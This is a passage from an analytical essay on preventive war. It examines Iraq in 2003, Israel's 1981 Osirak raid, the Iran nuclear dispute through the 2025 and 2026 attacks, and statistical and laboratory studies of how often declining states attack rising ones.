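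In the discussion below Kocher's essay, the political scientist David Lake objected that there seemed to be little uncertainty, since nearly everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing such weapons. Part of the answer is that the model concerns what a government can observe, and officials can feel certain when the evidence is poor. But Lake is still partly right, because the model assumes that the attacker knows it might be wrong and judges the odds correctly. American leaders overestimated the odds, so the war was partly a failure of judgement that better use of the same evidence might have prevented.

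The decision to cut the inspections short is even harder to explain with the model. The inspections were reducing the uncertainty in early 2003, and a government that mainly wanted to know whether Iraq had a nuclear programme should have let them continue. The administration argued that Saddam would deceive the inspectors again and that its troops could not wait in the Gulf indefinitely. Several senior officials had wanted to remove Saddam since the 1990s for other reasons. They might have favoured war even if they had expected Iraq to remain weak, so the invasion was not purely preventive.

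A government's willingness to act on weak evidence also matters. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Cheney said in November 2001 that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a bomb, the United States had to treat it as a certainty. If a government attacked whenever it correctly saw a 1 per cent chance of a hidden weapon, 99 out of 100 attacks would find nothing. That might be tolerable for secret searches, but not for invasions.

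### Bombing a reactor and removing a government

Suppose a government rates the harm from a hostile country's bomb at 100 units. A raid that does 1 unit of harm is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a bomb by more than 1 percentage point, while an invasion that does 40 has to lower it by more than 40 points. A government can therefore justify a raid with much weaker evidence than an invasion. But if a raid makes a bomb more likely, as the critics say of Osirak, it leaves the government worse off even if the raid itself does little harm.

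A raid also leaves the same rulers in power, with their scientists and a new grievance. Ford concludes that such strikes mainly gain time for other policies. Israel gained time in 1981, but nobody used it to change Saddam's aims or to find out what he was doing. An invasion can remove the rulers and so end the commitment problem, but the invader then has to govern the country. In 1954 Eisenhower asked his officers what they would do with a defeated Soviet Union, and the Bush administration had no adequate answer to the same question about Iraq.

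The United States could not have repeated the Israeli raid in 2003, because there was no equivalent of Osirak to bomb. After 1981, Soviet intelligence officers had taught the Iraqis to disguise and scatter their plants. A few air strikes could not have shown whether a secret programme existed. An occupying army could search the whole country, but so could the inspectors, at a tiny fraction of the cost, as long as Saddam continued to let them in.

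Israel's raid also carried little risk because Iraq could do little in return. Iraq had no border with Israel, and its army was busy fighting Iran. By contrast, General Gary Luck, the American commander in South Korea during the crisis over Yongbyon, warned that if the United States attacked the nuclear site there as Israel had attacked Osirak, the North Koreans would "be coming south".

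## Iran, 2003 to 2026: two decades of restraint, then two attacks

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two nuclear sites that Iran had hidden from international inspectors. For almost 23 years afterwards, Israel and the United States threatened Iran and sabotaged its nuclear programme, but neither bombed it. They then attacked Iran twice in less than nine months, in June 2025 and on 28 February 2026. The second attack began a war that still had no settlement in December 2026.

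### Reasons to wait

Iran was a harder target than Iraq had been in 1981. It had spread its nuclear programme over several sites, and it could retaliate. Hezbollah, a Lebanese militia armed by Iran, had thousands of rockets within range of Israeli cities, which protected Iran much as the artillery near Seoul protected North Korea. Iran's allies could attack American troops in Iraq, and Iran could threaten ships in the Strait of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passed.

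American analysts considered the danger less urgent than Israeli leaders did. In December 2007 US intelligence agencies judged that Iran had stopped trying to design a weapon four years earlier, in 2003, although it was still enriching uranium. George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that this finding made an attack very hard to justify. In 2008 he refused Israel's request for bombs that could reach underground plants.

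Many earlier warnings had also proved wrong. In 1992 Benjamin Netanyahu, later Israel's prime minister, said that Iran would be able to build a bomb within three to five years. In 1999 American intelligence agencies predicted that Iran would probably have a missile able to reach the United States by 2015. The Arms Control Association, an American group that favours negotiated limits on weapons, reported in *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026) that Iran still had no such missile when the war began. Sanctions and sabotage had slowed Iran down, so the forecasts were not always unreasonable, but officials who had seen several of them fail had good reason to doubt the next one.

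### The Israeli debate of 2010 to 2012

Netanyahu and his defence minister, Ehud Barak, came closest to ordering an attack between 2010 and 2012. Barak warned that Iran was about to enter a "zone of immunity" because it was installing centrifuges at Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. Israel's bombs could not destroy Fordow, though heavier American ones might. Israel would therefore lose the ability to stop Iran by force sooner than America would, and would then have to trust an American president to act for it.

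In 2010 the two men told the armed forces to prepare for an attack at short notice. The military chief, Gabi Ashkenazi, and the head of the Mossad, Meir Dagan, objected, and the order lapsed. After retiring, Dagan called an attack on Iran the stupidest idea he had ever heard.

In recordings that Israeli television broadcast in 2015, Barak said Israel did not attack Iran in 2010 because Ashkenazi would not confirm that the military was ready, in 2011 because two senior ministers changed their minds, and in 2012 because the proposed date clashed with a joint exercise with American forces. Barak had a reason to blame others, but his account suggests that Israel's restraint depended on a few people and on timing, and might not have lasted under a different cabinet.

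President Obama opposed an Israeli attack, but in March 2012 he said he would use force if necessary to keep Iran from getting a bomb. That September Netanyahu told the United Nations that Iran must not accumulate enough 20 per cent enriched uranium to make one bomb after further enrichment. Iran then stayed below that amount, partly by turning some of its uranium into reactor fuel. The threat of an Israeli attack probably also helped persuade European governments to stop buying Iranian oil. Some officials suspected that Israel had made the threat for that purpose.

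### Sabotage instead of war

The two governments slowed Iran's programme through sabotage, without starting a war. Their best-known operation used Stuxnet, a computer worm that infected Iran's main enrichment plant, at Natanz, in about 2009. It took over the controllers that set the centrifuges' speed and made the machines spin too fast and then too slowly, while the operators saw normal readings. Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

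Neither government has admitted to the operation. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that they had developed the worm together, and that one American aim was to convince Israel it did not need to bomb Iran. Between 2010 and 2012 attackers also killed four Iranian scientists, and Iran blamed Israel.

Sabotage takes few resources, and the victim can choose not to retaliate, as Syria did after Israel's unacknowledged raid in 2007. But the cyberattacks delayed Iran's nuclear program only briefly. American officials told Sanger that the delay was 18 months to two years, while some outside experts thought it was much shorter. Iran's total output of enriched uranium continued to grow in 2010.

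Sabotage could also make Iran speed up its nuclear programme. In November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier weapons work. Within days, parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 per cent. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and Iran announced that it would enrich to 60 per cent. It may have wanted to do so anyway, to gain leverage in talks with the new Biden administration, but the sabotage strengthened the argument for doing it immediately.

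### The 2015 agreement and its collapse

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme in an agreement with the United States and five other powers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran*, Iran had to cut its stock of enriched uranium by 98 per cent for fifteen years and its working centrifuges by two-thirds for ten. If inspectors suspected a violation, Iran had to let them into a site within 24 days. It received almost $100 billion in sanctions relief. The time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year.

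Inspectors could check these limits, but Netanyahu objected that they would expire, leaving a richer Iran free to build as many centrifuges as it liked. In his view, the agreement only postponed the shift in power. Its supporters answered that it would delay the shift by ten to fifteen years, far longer than bombing was likely to.

The agreement did not last long enough to settle this argument. It did not bind Obama's successor, and in 2018 President Trump withdrew, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. He wanted a broader deal that also covered Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. His sanctions cut Iran's oil exports by more than half, and in 2019 Iran began to exceed the limits. Biden failed to restore the agreement, and by then Iran had good reason to doubt that the United States would keep any promise after its next election.

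### Why an attack looked cheaper by 2025

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when Israel attacked in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). With further enrichment, that was enough for about ten bombs. Weapons grade is about 90 per cent, but going from 60 to 90 per cent is a small step. In natural uranium, only about one atom in 140 is the kind a bomb needs. For each of those atoms, enriching to 60 per cent removes more than 138 of the other 139, and reaching 90 per cent removes only about half an atom more on average.

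The Arms Control Association estimates that Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for several bombs within a week, and warheads probably within six months. In March 2025 US intelligence judged that Iran had no weapons programme and would need at least a year to be able to build a bomb (Kelanic 2026, *Why Iran talks should deal only with nuclear issues*). Both estimates put Iran much closer to a bomb than it had been under the 2015 agreement.

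Iran had been enriching uranium to 60 per cent since 2021, however, and nobody had attacked. The bigger change since then was that Iran had become less able to retaliate. Hamas, a Palestinian group that Iran supported, attacked Israel in October 2023, and Israel spent the next two years fighting Iran's allies. By the time it killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in September 2024, it had destroyed many of the group's rockets. That December, Syrian rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad, another ally of Iran.

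Iran also attacked Israel directly twice in 2024, with more than 300 drones and missiles in April and 180 ballistic missiles in October. Both attacks did little damage, and Israel responded to the second by bombing Iran's air defences and missile factories. By then, Iran had lost much of what had made it dangerous to attack.

### The twelve-day war of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations for the first time in twenty years, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel attacked that morning, while Iran and the United States were still negotiating. Netanyahu said Iran had begun taking steps to turn its uranium into weapons, but Israel published no evidence that convinced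 American analysts.

Israeli aircraft bombed nuclear sites and missile factories and killed senior officers and nuclear scientists. Israel controlled the skies over Iran within days. On 21 June the United States joined the war, dropping its heaviest conventional bombs on Fordow and Natanz and firing missiles at Isfahan. Iran gave warning before it fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, and the attack hurt no Americans. A ceasefire soon followed. The war killed more than 1,000 people in Iran and about thirty in Israel.

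Trump said the attack had obliterated Iran's nuclear programme. It did put the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow out of action. The Pentagon thought the programme might be delayed by up to two years, while the IAEA expected a delay of months. These estimates measure different things, since a country can lose its main plants and still rebuild a few centrifuges quickly. Iran's enriched uranium was the larger problem. The Arms Control Association reports that most of it was probably in tunnels at Isfahan, too deep for even the heaviest American bombs, so the United States attacked the entrances instead.

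Because of the attack, the outside world also lost most of its knowledge of the programme. That November, the IAEA (2025) reported that its inspectors had returned to Iran, but only to sites that the attackers had not hit. Before the war, inspectors had at least known how much enriched uranium Iran had declared and where it was.

### Two days before the second attack

By late December 2025, Iran's currency had collapsed and protests were spreading across the country. The government killed more than 6,000 protesters, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Trump threatened to intervene, then resumed talks while assembling the largest American force in the region since 2003.

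American and Iranian negotiators met three times in February, with Oman mediating. At the last meeting, on 26 February in Geneva, Iran reportedly offered to stop enriching for several years, accept broad inspections and not accumulate enriched uranium. After the pause, it wanted to run thirty groups of advanced centrifuges and enrich up to 20 per cent. The United States reportedly proposed a longer pause, then a token enrichment programme and free reactor fuel.

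Oman's foreign minister said on 27 February that an agreement was "within our reach". Trump said the same day that he was "not happy" with how Iran was negotiating. The United States and Israel attacked the next morning, although negotiators had planned technical talks for the following week.

The Arms Control Association concludes that the administration did not exhaust diplomacy. It concedes that Iran was asking for more enrichment than it needed and more than Washington could accept, but thinks Iran would have settled for less. That is plausible, though a mediator has reason to sound hopeful, and nobody can know what Iran would have signed. Iran's offer also did not settle what would happen after the pause, when Iran might have recovered its strength and a later American government might have been less willing to fight.

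### The case for the attack and the case against it

The administration gave at least three reasons for attacking. Trump said Iran was rebuilding its nuclear programme and developing missiles that could soon reach the United States. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, argued that Iran was building missiles and drones as a "conventional shield" behind which it could pursue a bomb. Marco Rubio said the United States had to act before Iran retaliated for an Israeli attack. Hegseth also suggested Iran was planning to strike first.

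Hegseth's point about the shield was the strongest, because it did not depend on Iran being close to a bomb. Kelanic reports estimates that the June war cut Iran's stock of ballistic missiles from 2,500 to between 1,000 and 1,200, and that it was back to about 2,000 by November. American officials said Iran was making 100 a month. With enough missiles, Iran could have deterred another attack on its nuclear plants, so Hegseth's argument was a preventive one.

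The evidence that Iran posed an imminent threat was much weaker. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said on 2 March that his agency saw no "structured program to manufacture nuclear weapons" in Iran. The next day he told CNN that Iran had not been days or weeks from a bomb. On the day of the attack, an American official also described the nuclear threat as a long-term ambition and conventional missiles as the short-term danger.

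The Arms Control Association adds that Iran would have needed longer to build a bomb in February 2026 than before the June war. Nobody had evidence that it was enriching uranium or digging up its stock. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated that Iran might need until 2035 or later to build as many as sixty missiles able to reach the United States, if it chose to try. As of 2 March, Grossi said, the attackers had not hit any nuclear facilities, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent nuclear danger.

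The Association had opposed an attack beforehand, so its judgement of American motives deserves some caution. But its argument about imminence relies on evidence from inspectors, American intelligence and officials' own statements. The administration published nothing comparable in reply.

Eight days before the war, the Association warned in *Renewed U.S. Military Attacks on Iran Not Justified on Nonproliferation Grounds* (2026) that a strike could lead to a "long, expensive and bloody regional war". It also expected an attack to strengthen the Iranians who thought only a nuclear bomb could protect them.

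### A war without a settlement

On the first day, an Israeli air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump called on Iranians to take over their government. They did not, and a clerical assembly chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and also hit airports, oil facilities and data centres in the Gulf states. It closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping, and the United States blockaded Iran's ports.

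Trump had predicted a war of "four to five weeks", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Months Into the Iran War* (2026). Iran's mild response in June 2025 may have encouraged him. But a government that expects to survive has a reason to limit its retaliation, and in 2026 the attackers were trying to overthrow the Iranian government.

A ceasefire on 8 April stopped most of the fighting. In June the two governments signed a memorandum that gave them sixty days to agree on Iran's nuclear programme and on sanctions. The truce broke down within two weeks, and in July American aircraft bombed Iran for thirteen nights in a row. The deadline passed in August without a deal, and both sides continued to attack occasionally.

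On 5 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said talks could resume if Washington was serious, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). The same day, an Iranian naval commander said the Strait of Hormuz was still closed and traffic had fallen from more than 3,600 ships a month to five or six a day.

| | Before June 2025 | Before February 2026 | Late 2026 |
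|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants | Natanz and Fordow running | Neither running | Both badly damaged; Isfahan plant uninspected |
| 60% uranium | About 440 kg, declared to inspectors | Probably in tunnels at Isfahan | Size and location unverified |
| Inspectors' access | Declared sites | Some undamaged sites | Only the Bushehr power plant in the latest quarter |
| Strait of Hormuz | Open | Open | Closed to most ships |

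Iran's enriched uranium is the hardest part of the dispute. Iran has not told inspectors what happened to it (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Reuters, 2026). In November Araghchi said a deal was feasible if the uranium stayed in Iran, to use as Iran saw fit (Europa Press, *Irán ve factible un acuerdo con EEUU sobre su uranio enriquecido*, 2026).

Iran still says it does not want nuclear weapons. But some members of its parliament submitted a bill in September to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate among those in power about whether to change course. Critics predicted this debate, but it does not show that Iran has decided to build a bomb. Such a decision would be hard to detect because inspectors are shut out.

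The war has badly hurt everyone involved. A human rights group has documented 1,701 civilian deaths in Iran, including at least some of the 175 or more people killed when an American strike hit a school. The war has displaced up to 3.2 million people and killed at least thirteen American service members. By July, Hegseth had put the cost to the United States at $37.5 billion. Iran's oil exports in August were about 85 per cent below their pre-war level, according to Cyprus Mail's *US-Iran war sinks into energy trench warfare six months on* (2026). Countries that took no part have paid more for fuel and fertiliser.

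The attackers weakened Iran's armed forces, but Asharq Al-Awsat's *For Iran, Flexing Control Over Hormuz Is a New Deterrent* reports that, after weeks of war, American officials estimated Iran still had about 40 per cent of its attack drones and more than 60 per cent of its missile launchers. Those were enough to threaten shipping. Iran had long been able to close the Strait of Hormuz, but it had now shown that it would, and that the United States could not easily reopen it.

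### Fear or opportunity

In June 2025, Iran was getting closer to a bomb while its allies and air defences were getting weaker. Its nuclear progress gave Israel a reason to attack, and its growing weakness meant Israel could expect to lose less by attacking. Fear of a nuclear Iran was probably necessary for the June attack, since Israel had held that fear for decades and had few other reasons to bomb enrichment plants. But the fear alone does not explain the timing, because Israel had tolerated 60 per cent enrichment for four years.

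Opportunity explains more of the February attack. Iran's nuclear programme was in ruins, and Iran looked more vulnerable than at any time since Iraq invaded it in 1980, according to Africanews' *Six months into Iran war there is no end in sight* (2026). Its missile force was recovering, so a purely preventive motive is possible. But attackers with only that motive should have been content with an Iran that stayed as weak as it was, and their call for a new government suggests they wanted more. The records that might settle the question are still secret, as Germany's were in 1914.

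These attacks make preventive war look less rare, but the years of restraint before them still count as evidence that it is rare, because Israel and the United States had a motive and some ability to attack throughout. The two attacks should not count as independent cases, since the second followed from the first, which left the uranium in place and drove the inspectors out.

The long peace was a poor guide to the future, since even a 5 per cent chance of attack each year adds up to about 69 per cent over 23 years. A rivalry can therefore look stable for two decades and still be likely to end in an attack, especially if what deters an attack can disappear within a year, as Hezbollah's rockets and Assad's government largely did in 2024.

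## How often states strike, and what separates the cases

Israel and the United States waited almost 23 years before they bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. The rate of attack is 100 per cent if we count rivals, since both eventually attacked, but only about 4 per cent if we count years, since each attacked in about one year out of 23. Scholars disagree about how common preventive war is largely because they have used different units and definitions.

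### Wars with a preventive motive

The simplest method is to list wars and ask why the attacker fought. Lindley (2006) did this for 79 interstate wars from 1816 to 1997 in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*. His best estimate is that 29 per cent, about 23 wars, were preventive or preemptive, with a range of 19 to 33 per cent. He used databases that label some states as revisionist, meaning they wanted to change the existing order, and counted any attack on a revisionist state by a state content with that order as preventive or preemptive. The databases don't record how imminent the threat was, so he could not separate preventive wars from preemptive ones.

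Lindley's rule leaves out declining states that also wanted more territory, as Japan did in 1941. Oddly, the attackers in the wars it counts had less than half the power of the states they attacked, whereas theories of preventive war usually describe a state that attacks while it is still ahead. Many of these attackers seem to have been weaker states acting out of desperation.

In a 1995 article, Dan Reiter found only three preemptive wars since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on its neighbours in 1967. If he is right, about 20 of Lindley's 23 wars were preventive, which is a quarter of all major wars.

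Richard Ned Lebow's figures in *The Past and Future of War* are lower. He examined 94 wars since 1648 that involved at least one leading or rising power and killed more than 1,000 people. He identified 107 motives for starting them, since some wars had more than one. Of these, 62 (58 per cent) were the desire for standing, meaning a higher rank among states, and 19 (18 per cent) were security. The rest were mostly revenge and material gain. His security category also includes preemptive wars and wars to save a regime, so preventive wars can make up only part of the 19.

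Lebow also found that dominant powers had not started any wars against rising powers, even though a strict reading of power politics recommends such attacks. But this finding depends on how he classified states. He treated both Germany and Russia in 1914 as established great powers, so the best-known preventive war does not count as an attack by a dominant power on a rising one.

He assigned the motives by judgement, and he was testing his own theory that standing matters most. He tried to correct for this by giving other motives the benefit of the doubt. For example, he listed security as an equal motive for the First World War, although he thought standing was the main one. He ran no tests of statistical significance, arguing that his list included every relevant war, which a reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly called debatable.

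### Adding the years of peace

To measure how often states with a preventive motive attack, researchers have to study rivals that stayed at peace as well as those that fought, because a list of wars can only show how often attackers had the motive. Lemke (2003) ran the first general statistical test of this kind in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*. He found that the motive was often present but had no consistent effect on the probability of war.

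Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson reached a different result in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015). Leaders act on the shift in power they expect, which may differ from the one that later occurs, so Bell and Johnson built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power. When a state's expected chance of winning a future war rose, other states became more likely to start a war against it.

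The two results are compatible if the motive is common but adds only a little to a small risk. *Commitment Problems*, a chapter of an online course in conflict research, finds that larger shifts in relative capabilities over the coming year made a military dispute more likely, but that the practical difference was negligible. It covers pairs of states with a realistic chance of fighting each other between 1816 and 2010, and measures how much the ratio of their capabilities changed from one year to the next. The median change was 0.05, compared with 0.09 when one country's capabilities grow by 10 per cent and the other's stay the same.

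That exercise probably understates the effect. It uses the shift that actually followed, which leaders may not have foreseen, and it covers only the next year, while German generals in 1914 were looking three years ahead. It also counts disputes that the rising state started.

In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent started instead with declining states and looked at what they did. They identified eighteen cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking of economic output and stayed down for at least five years. In at least eleven, and perhaps as many as fifteen, the declining power retrenched, for example by cutting military spending or relying more on allies. This is the best evidence that war is not the usual response to decline, although the sample is small and economic rank is only a rough guide to what leaders feared.

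### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are easier to study because the expected shift has a clear cause. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as seriously considered if a leader or cabinet-level official approved it, asked another country to help, or argued for it in private.

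States were more likely to attack a nuclear program, or seriously consider it, if they had fought the target country before, if the target was highly autocratic and if the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged. Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held states back. Another team reran their data and code and got the same estimate for previous conflict, according to *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replication studies, which confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases.

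Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes more than a dozen attacks on nuclear sites since 1941. Most took place during wars that had other causes. The Allies bombed a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1943, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. Excluding Iran, Fuhrmann also names about ten pairs of countries in which one considered attacking the other's nuclear sites but did not. In the 1970s, for instance, the Soviet Union asked the United States to help destroy a South African plant, and the United States did not respond positively.

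The finding about retaliation is hard to reconcile with the cases. Fuhrmann himself attributes American restraint towards China and North Korea partly to the military losses the United States expected. One likely reason is that a state already at war faces retaliation anyway, so the prospect of more does little to deter it. Wartime attacks are therefore weak evidence of how a government at peace would weigh the same threat.

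In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) counted only two peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. They thought an attack on Iran was less likely than news coverage implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries exchanged missile and air attacks in 2024, and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites the following year. This sequence fits their theory that states are more likely to strike countries they have already fought, but the 2024 fighting also weakened Iran, which could explain the bombing just as well.

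They also studied what sixteen attacks between 1942 and 2007 achieved. The peacetime raids only modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks did worse because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important plants were. The most successful attacks came long before the target could have built a bomb, when the legal case for attacking was weakest.

### Preventive war in the laboratory

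Experimenters, unlike historians, can set the size of a power shift. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had pairs of players divide one prize and then a second. The rising player made both offers. The declining player could accept an offer or fight for both prizes at once, and was more likely to win a fight in the first round than in the second.

The game is like the Tarvia and Ostrel example, except that a fight in the second round cancels the division made in the first. In the main version, the shift is large enough that theory predicts war every time.

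Preventive wars were less common when the shift was smaller and when the rising player could make a binding promise about the second prize, but these differences were much smaller than the theory predicts. Letting the players exchange messages reduced fighting, as did pairing the same players repeatedly. Very high costs almost eliminated preventive war, provided the rising player offered nearly everything in the first round. Abbink and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Dustin Tingley in which players fought more preventive wars when future rounds counted for more.

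These laboratory results show that the logic of the commitment problem affects real decisions, and that people often overcome the problem even when theory predicts they won't. We can't infer from them how a cabinet would behave, because the participants risked only a little money and answered to nobody.

### What the counts miss

Preventive war looks more frequent than it is because attacks are public and restraint is poorly recorded. A government that considers an attack and drops the idea may leave only a secret memorandum. One that never thought of attacking leaves no record at all, and such governments may be the most common. Historians know about Kennedy's interest in striking China because the United States declassified the papers, but they still can't tell whether the Soviet Union planned to attack China in 1969. Lists of considered attacks therefore tend to include too many American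 cases.

Other cases are missing from the record because the threat of attack worked. Suppose 30 governments want nuclear weapons and 20 give up because they fear an attack. The other ten go ahead, mostly because they expect their rivals to hold back, and a rival bombs one of them. The record would contain ten programmes and one attack, which makes the danger look small, even though an attack or the fear of one affected 21 of the 30 governments. The programmes that go ahead are also unusual, because their governments had reason to think they would not be attacked.

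A rising state can also reduce the shift in power. Fuerst argues in *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts* (2010) that rising states often avoid an attack by limiting their own strength or making public promises that would harm their leaders if broken. West Germany reassured France this way between 1949 and 1955 by joining the European Coal and Steel Community and rearming only within a Western alliance. A statistical study would record a small shift followed by peace, but the data wouldn't show that fear of a French reaction had helped keep the shift small.

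Scholars also disagree about motive. Reiter classes the First World War as preemptive, Copeland as preventive, and Lebow as a war for standing and security. Reiter also classes China's entry into the Korean War as preemptive. Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, told The International Security Podcast that it looked preventive, because China seemed to want to keep American forces from settling on its border, but he added that nobody could be certain this was the main motive.

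The most recent large war in Europe is also hard to classify. In *Putin's Preventive War*, Posen argues that Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 because Western training and weapons were making it harder to keep Ukraine out of NATO by force. Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, gave a similar explanation. But Vladimir Putin had also denied that Ukraine was a separate nation, which suggests that he might have wanted to control it even if the military balance had been stable. Reclassifying a few large wars like this one would change the estimate of how common preventive war is.

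### The cases side by side

Statistics are too coarse to show why similar governments chose differently, so the table compares individual cases. It describes what leaders expected at the time, as far as the records show, though these expectations were often wrong.

According to Fuhrmann, the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi considered attacking Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta in 1982 and again in 1984, and India sought to carry out the attack jointly with Israel. She approved a plan but called it off at the last minute. In 1984 Pakistani officials also considered attacking India's nuclear sites.

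| Case | Expected shift | How certain | Cost of fighting | Solve or delay | Alternatives | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1905 | Russian recovery, with no clear date | Vague | Low | Unclear | Splitting the rival alliance | No attack |
| Germany, 1914 | Large, by about 1917 | High, to the generals | High if Britain fought | Solve, if Germany won | Few | War |
| Britain and France, 1936 | Large and fast, but Britain expected to catch up | Disputed | High | Probably delay | Rearmament | No attack |
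| US and Soviet Union, 1945–54 | First bomb, then a large arsenal within about ten years | High, but not the dates | Very high | Delay, without an occupation | Containment | No attack |
| US and China, 1964 | First bomb soon, with little military effect for years | High, but effect disputed | Moderate, with a risk of wider war | Delay of 4–5 years | Deterrence | No attack |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Slow growth of a tiny arsenal | High | Very high | Delay | Threats and talks | No attack |
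| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | First bomb, after 1985 by some estimates | Disputed | Low | Delay | Safeguards and diplomacy | Raid |
| India and Pakistan, 1984 | First bomb within years | Fairly high | War with Pakistan | Delay | India's own bomb | No attack |
| US and North Korea, 1994 | Five or six more bombs, soon | High | Very high | Delay | Negotiated freeze | Agreement |
| US and Iraq, 2003 | First bomb by about 2010 | Low, but officials felt sure | Low | Solve, by removing Saddam | Inspections | Invasion |
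| Israel, US and Iran, 2003–24 | First bomb, often forecast within a few years | Low to moderate | High | Delay | Sabotage, sanctions, 2015 agreement | Sabotage, no bombing of nuclear sites |
| Israel, US and Iran, June 2025 | Bombs within months, if Iran chose | Capability clear, intention disputed | Much lower than before | Delay | Talks under way | Twelve-day war |
| Israel, US and Iran, February 2026 | Missile force recovering, bomb further off | Mixed | Low | Solve, by changing the government | Talks under way | War |

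These cases are well documented and mostly famous, so they can't show what share of all such cases ended in an attack.

### What best explains the difference

Of the factors in the table, the harm leaders expected their own side to suffer in a war best separates the attacks from the cases of restraint. They expected little harm in four of the five attacks and a lot in most of the cases of restraint. Iran is the best test because the expected harm fell before Israel decided to attack. Israel had tolerated Iran's nuclear progress for years, then attacked within nine months of killing Hezbollah's leader.

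Wanting to fight can also lead leaders to expect an easy war. Lebow finds that leaders who believe they have to go to war play down the risks and seek out encouraging advice. This may partly explain why the Bush administration expected an easy war in Iraq. Israel's judgement in 2025 is better evidence, because Iran's allies had visibly weakened.

Doubt about what an attack would achieve helps explain restraint only in combination with the losses a government expects. Israel attacked in 1981 and June 2025 although it could expect little more than a delay, but it also expected light losses. The attackers in 1914, 2003 and 2026 ran larger risks, but they hoped for a more lasting result. No government in the table knowingly started a war with very heavy losses just to gain time. The United States would have had to do so to attack the Soviet Union in 1950 or North Korea in 1994, and it refused.

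Leaders who expect a war to solve their problem are often wrong. Lindley and Schildkraut found that the initiating state won 55 per cent of the 79 large interstate wars since 1815, but only 33 per cent of the 23 since 1945. In Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019), Silverstone argues that in the vast majority of cases the attacker created a greater danger than the one it feared. His claim is harder to establish than a win rate, because nobody can observe what the rival would have done if left alone, which is also the question in dispute over Osirak.

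Every attacker after 1914 had a less drastic alternative available when it struck, so having an alternative is not enough to prevent an attack. The cases differ in whether leaders trusted the alternative to work. Truman's advisers believed that rearmament could contain the Soviet Union, and the United States could afford it. Begin did not believe that French technicians and inspectors would stop Saddam. The rising state can influence this judgement. Fuerst argues that Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 largely because Egypt, for domestic reasons, was unwilling to reassure it.

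The belief that a stronger rival would be tolerable helps explain why the United States left China alone in 1964. Robert Johnson of the State Department argued that a Chinese bomb would change little, while Begin thought an Iraqi bomb could destroy Israel. Fuhrmann suggests that Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. But this belief is more useful for predicting which states will consider an attack than which will carry one out. China and North Korea were both autocracies that had fought the United States and opposed its policies. They had all the features that Fuhrmann and Kreps associate with an attack, but neither was attacked.

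Uncertainty about the future explains the least, because it can encourage a strike as well as discourage one. It probably helped to restrain Germany in 1905 and the United States while Iran's nuclear programme advanced slowly, but doubt about whether Iraq had a hidden weapons programme contributed to the invasion in 2003. The United States also attacked neither the Soviet Union nor China, though it was fairly sure that both would get the bomb.

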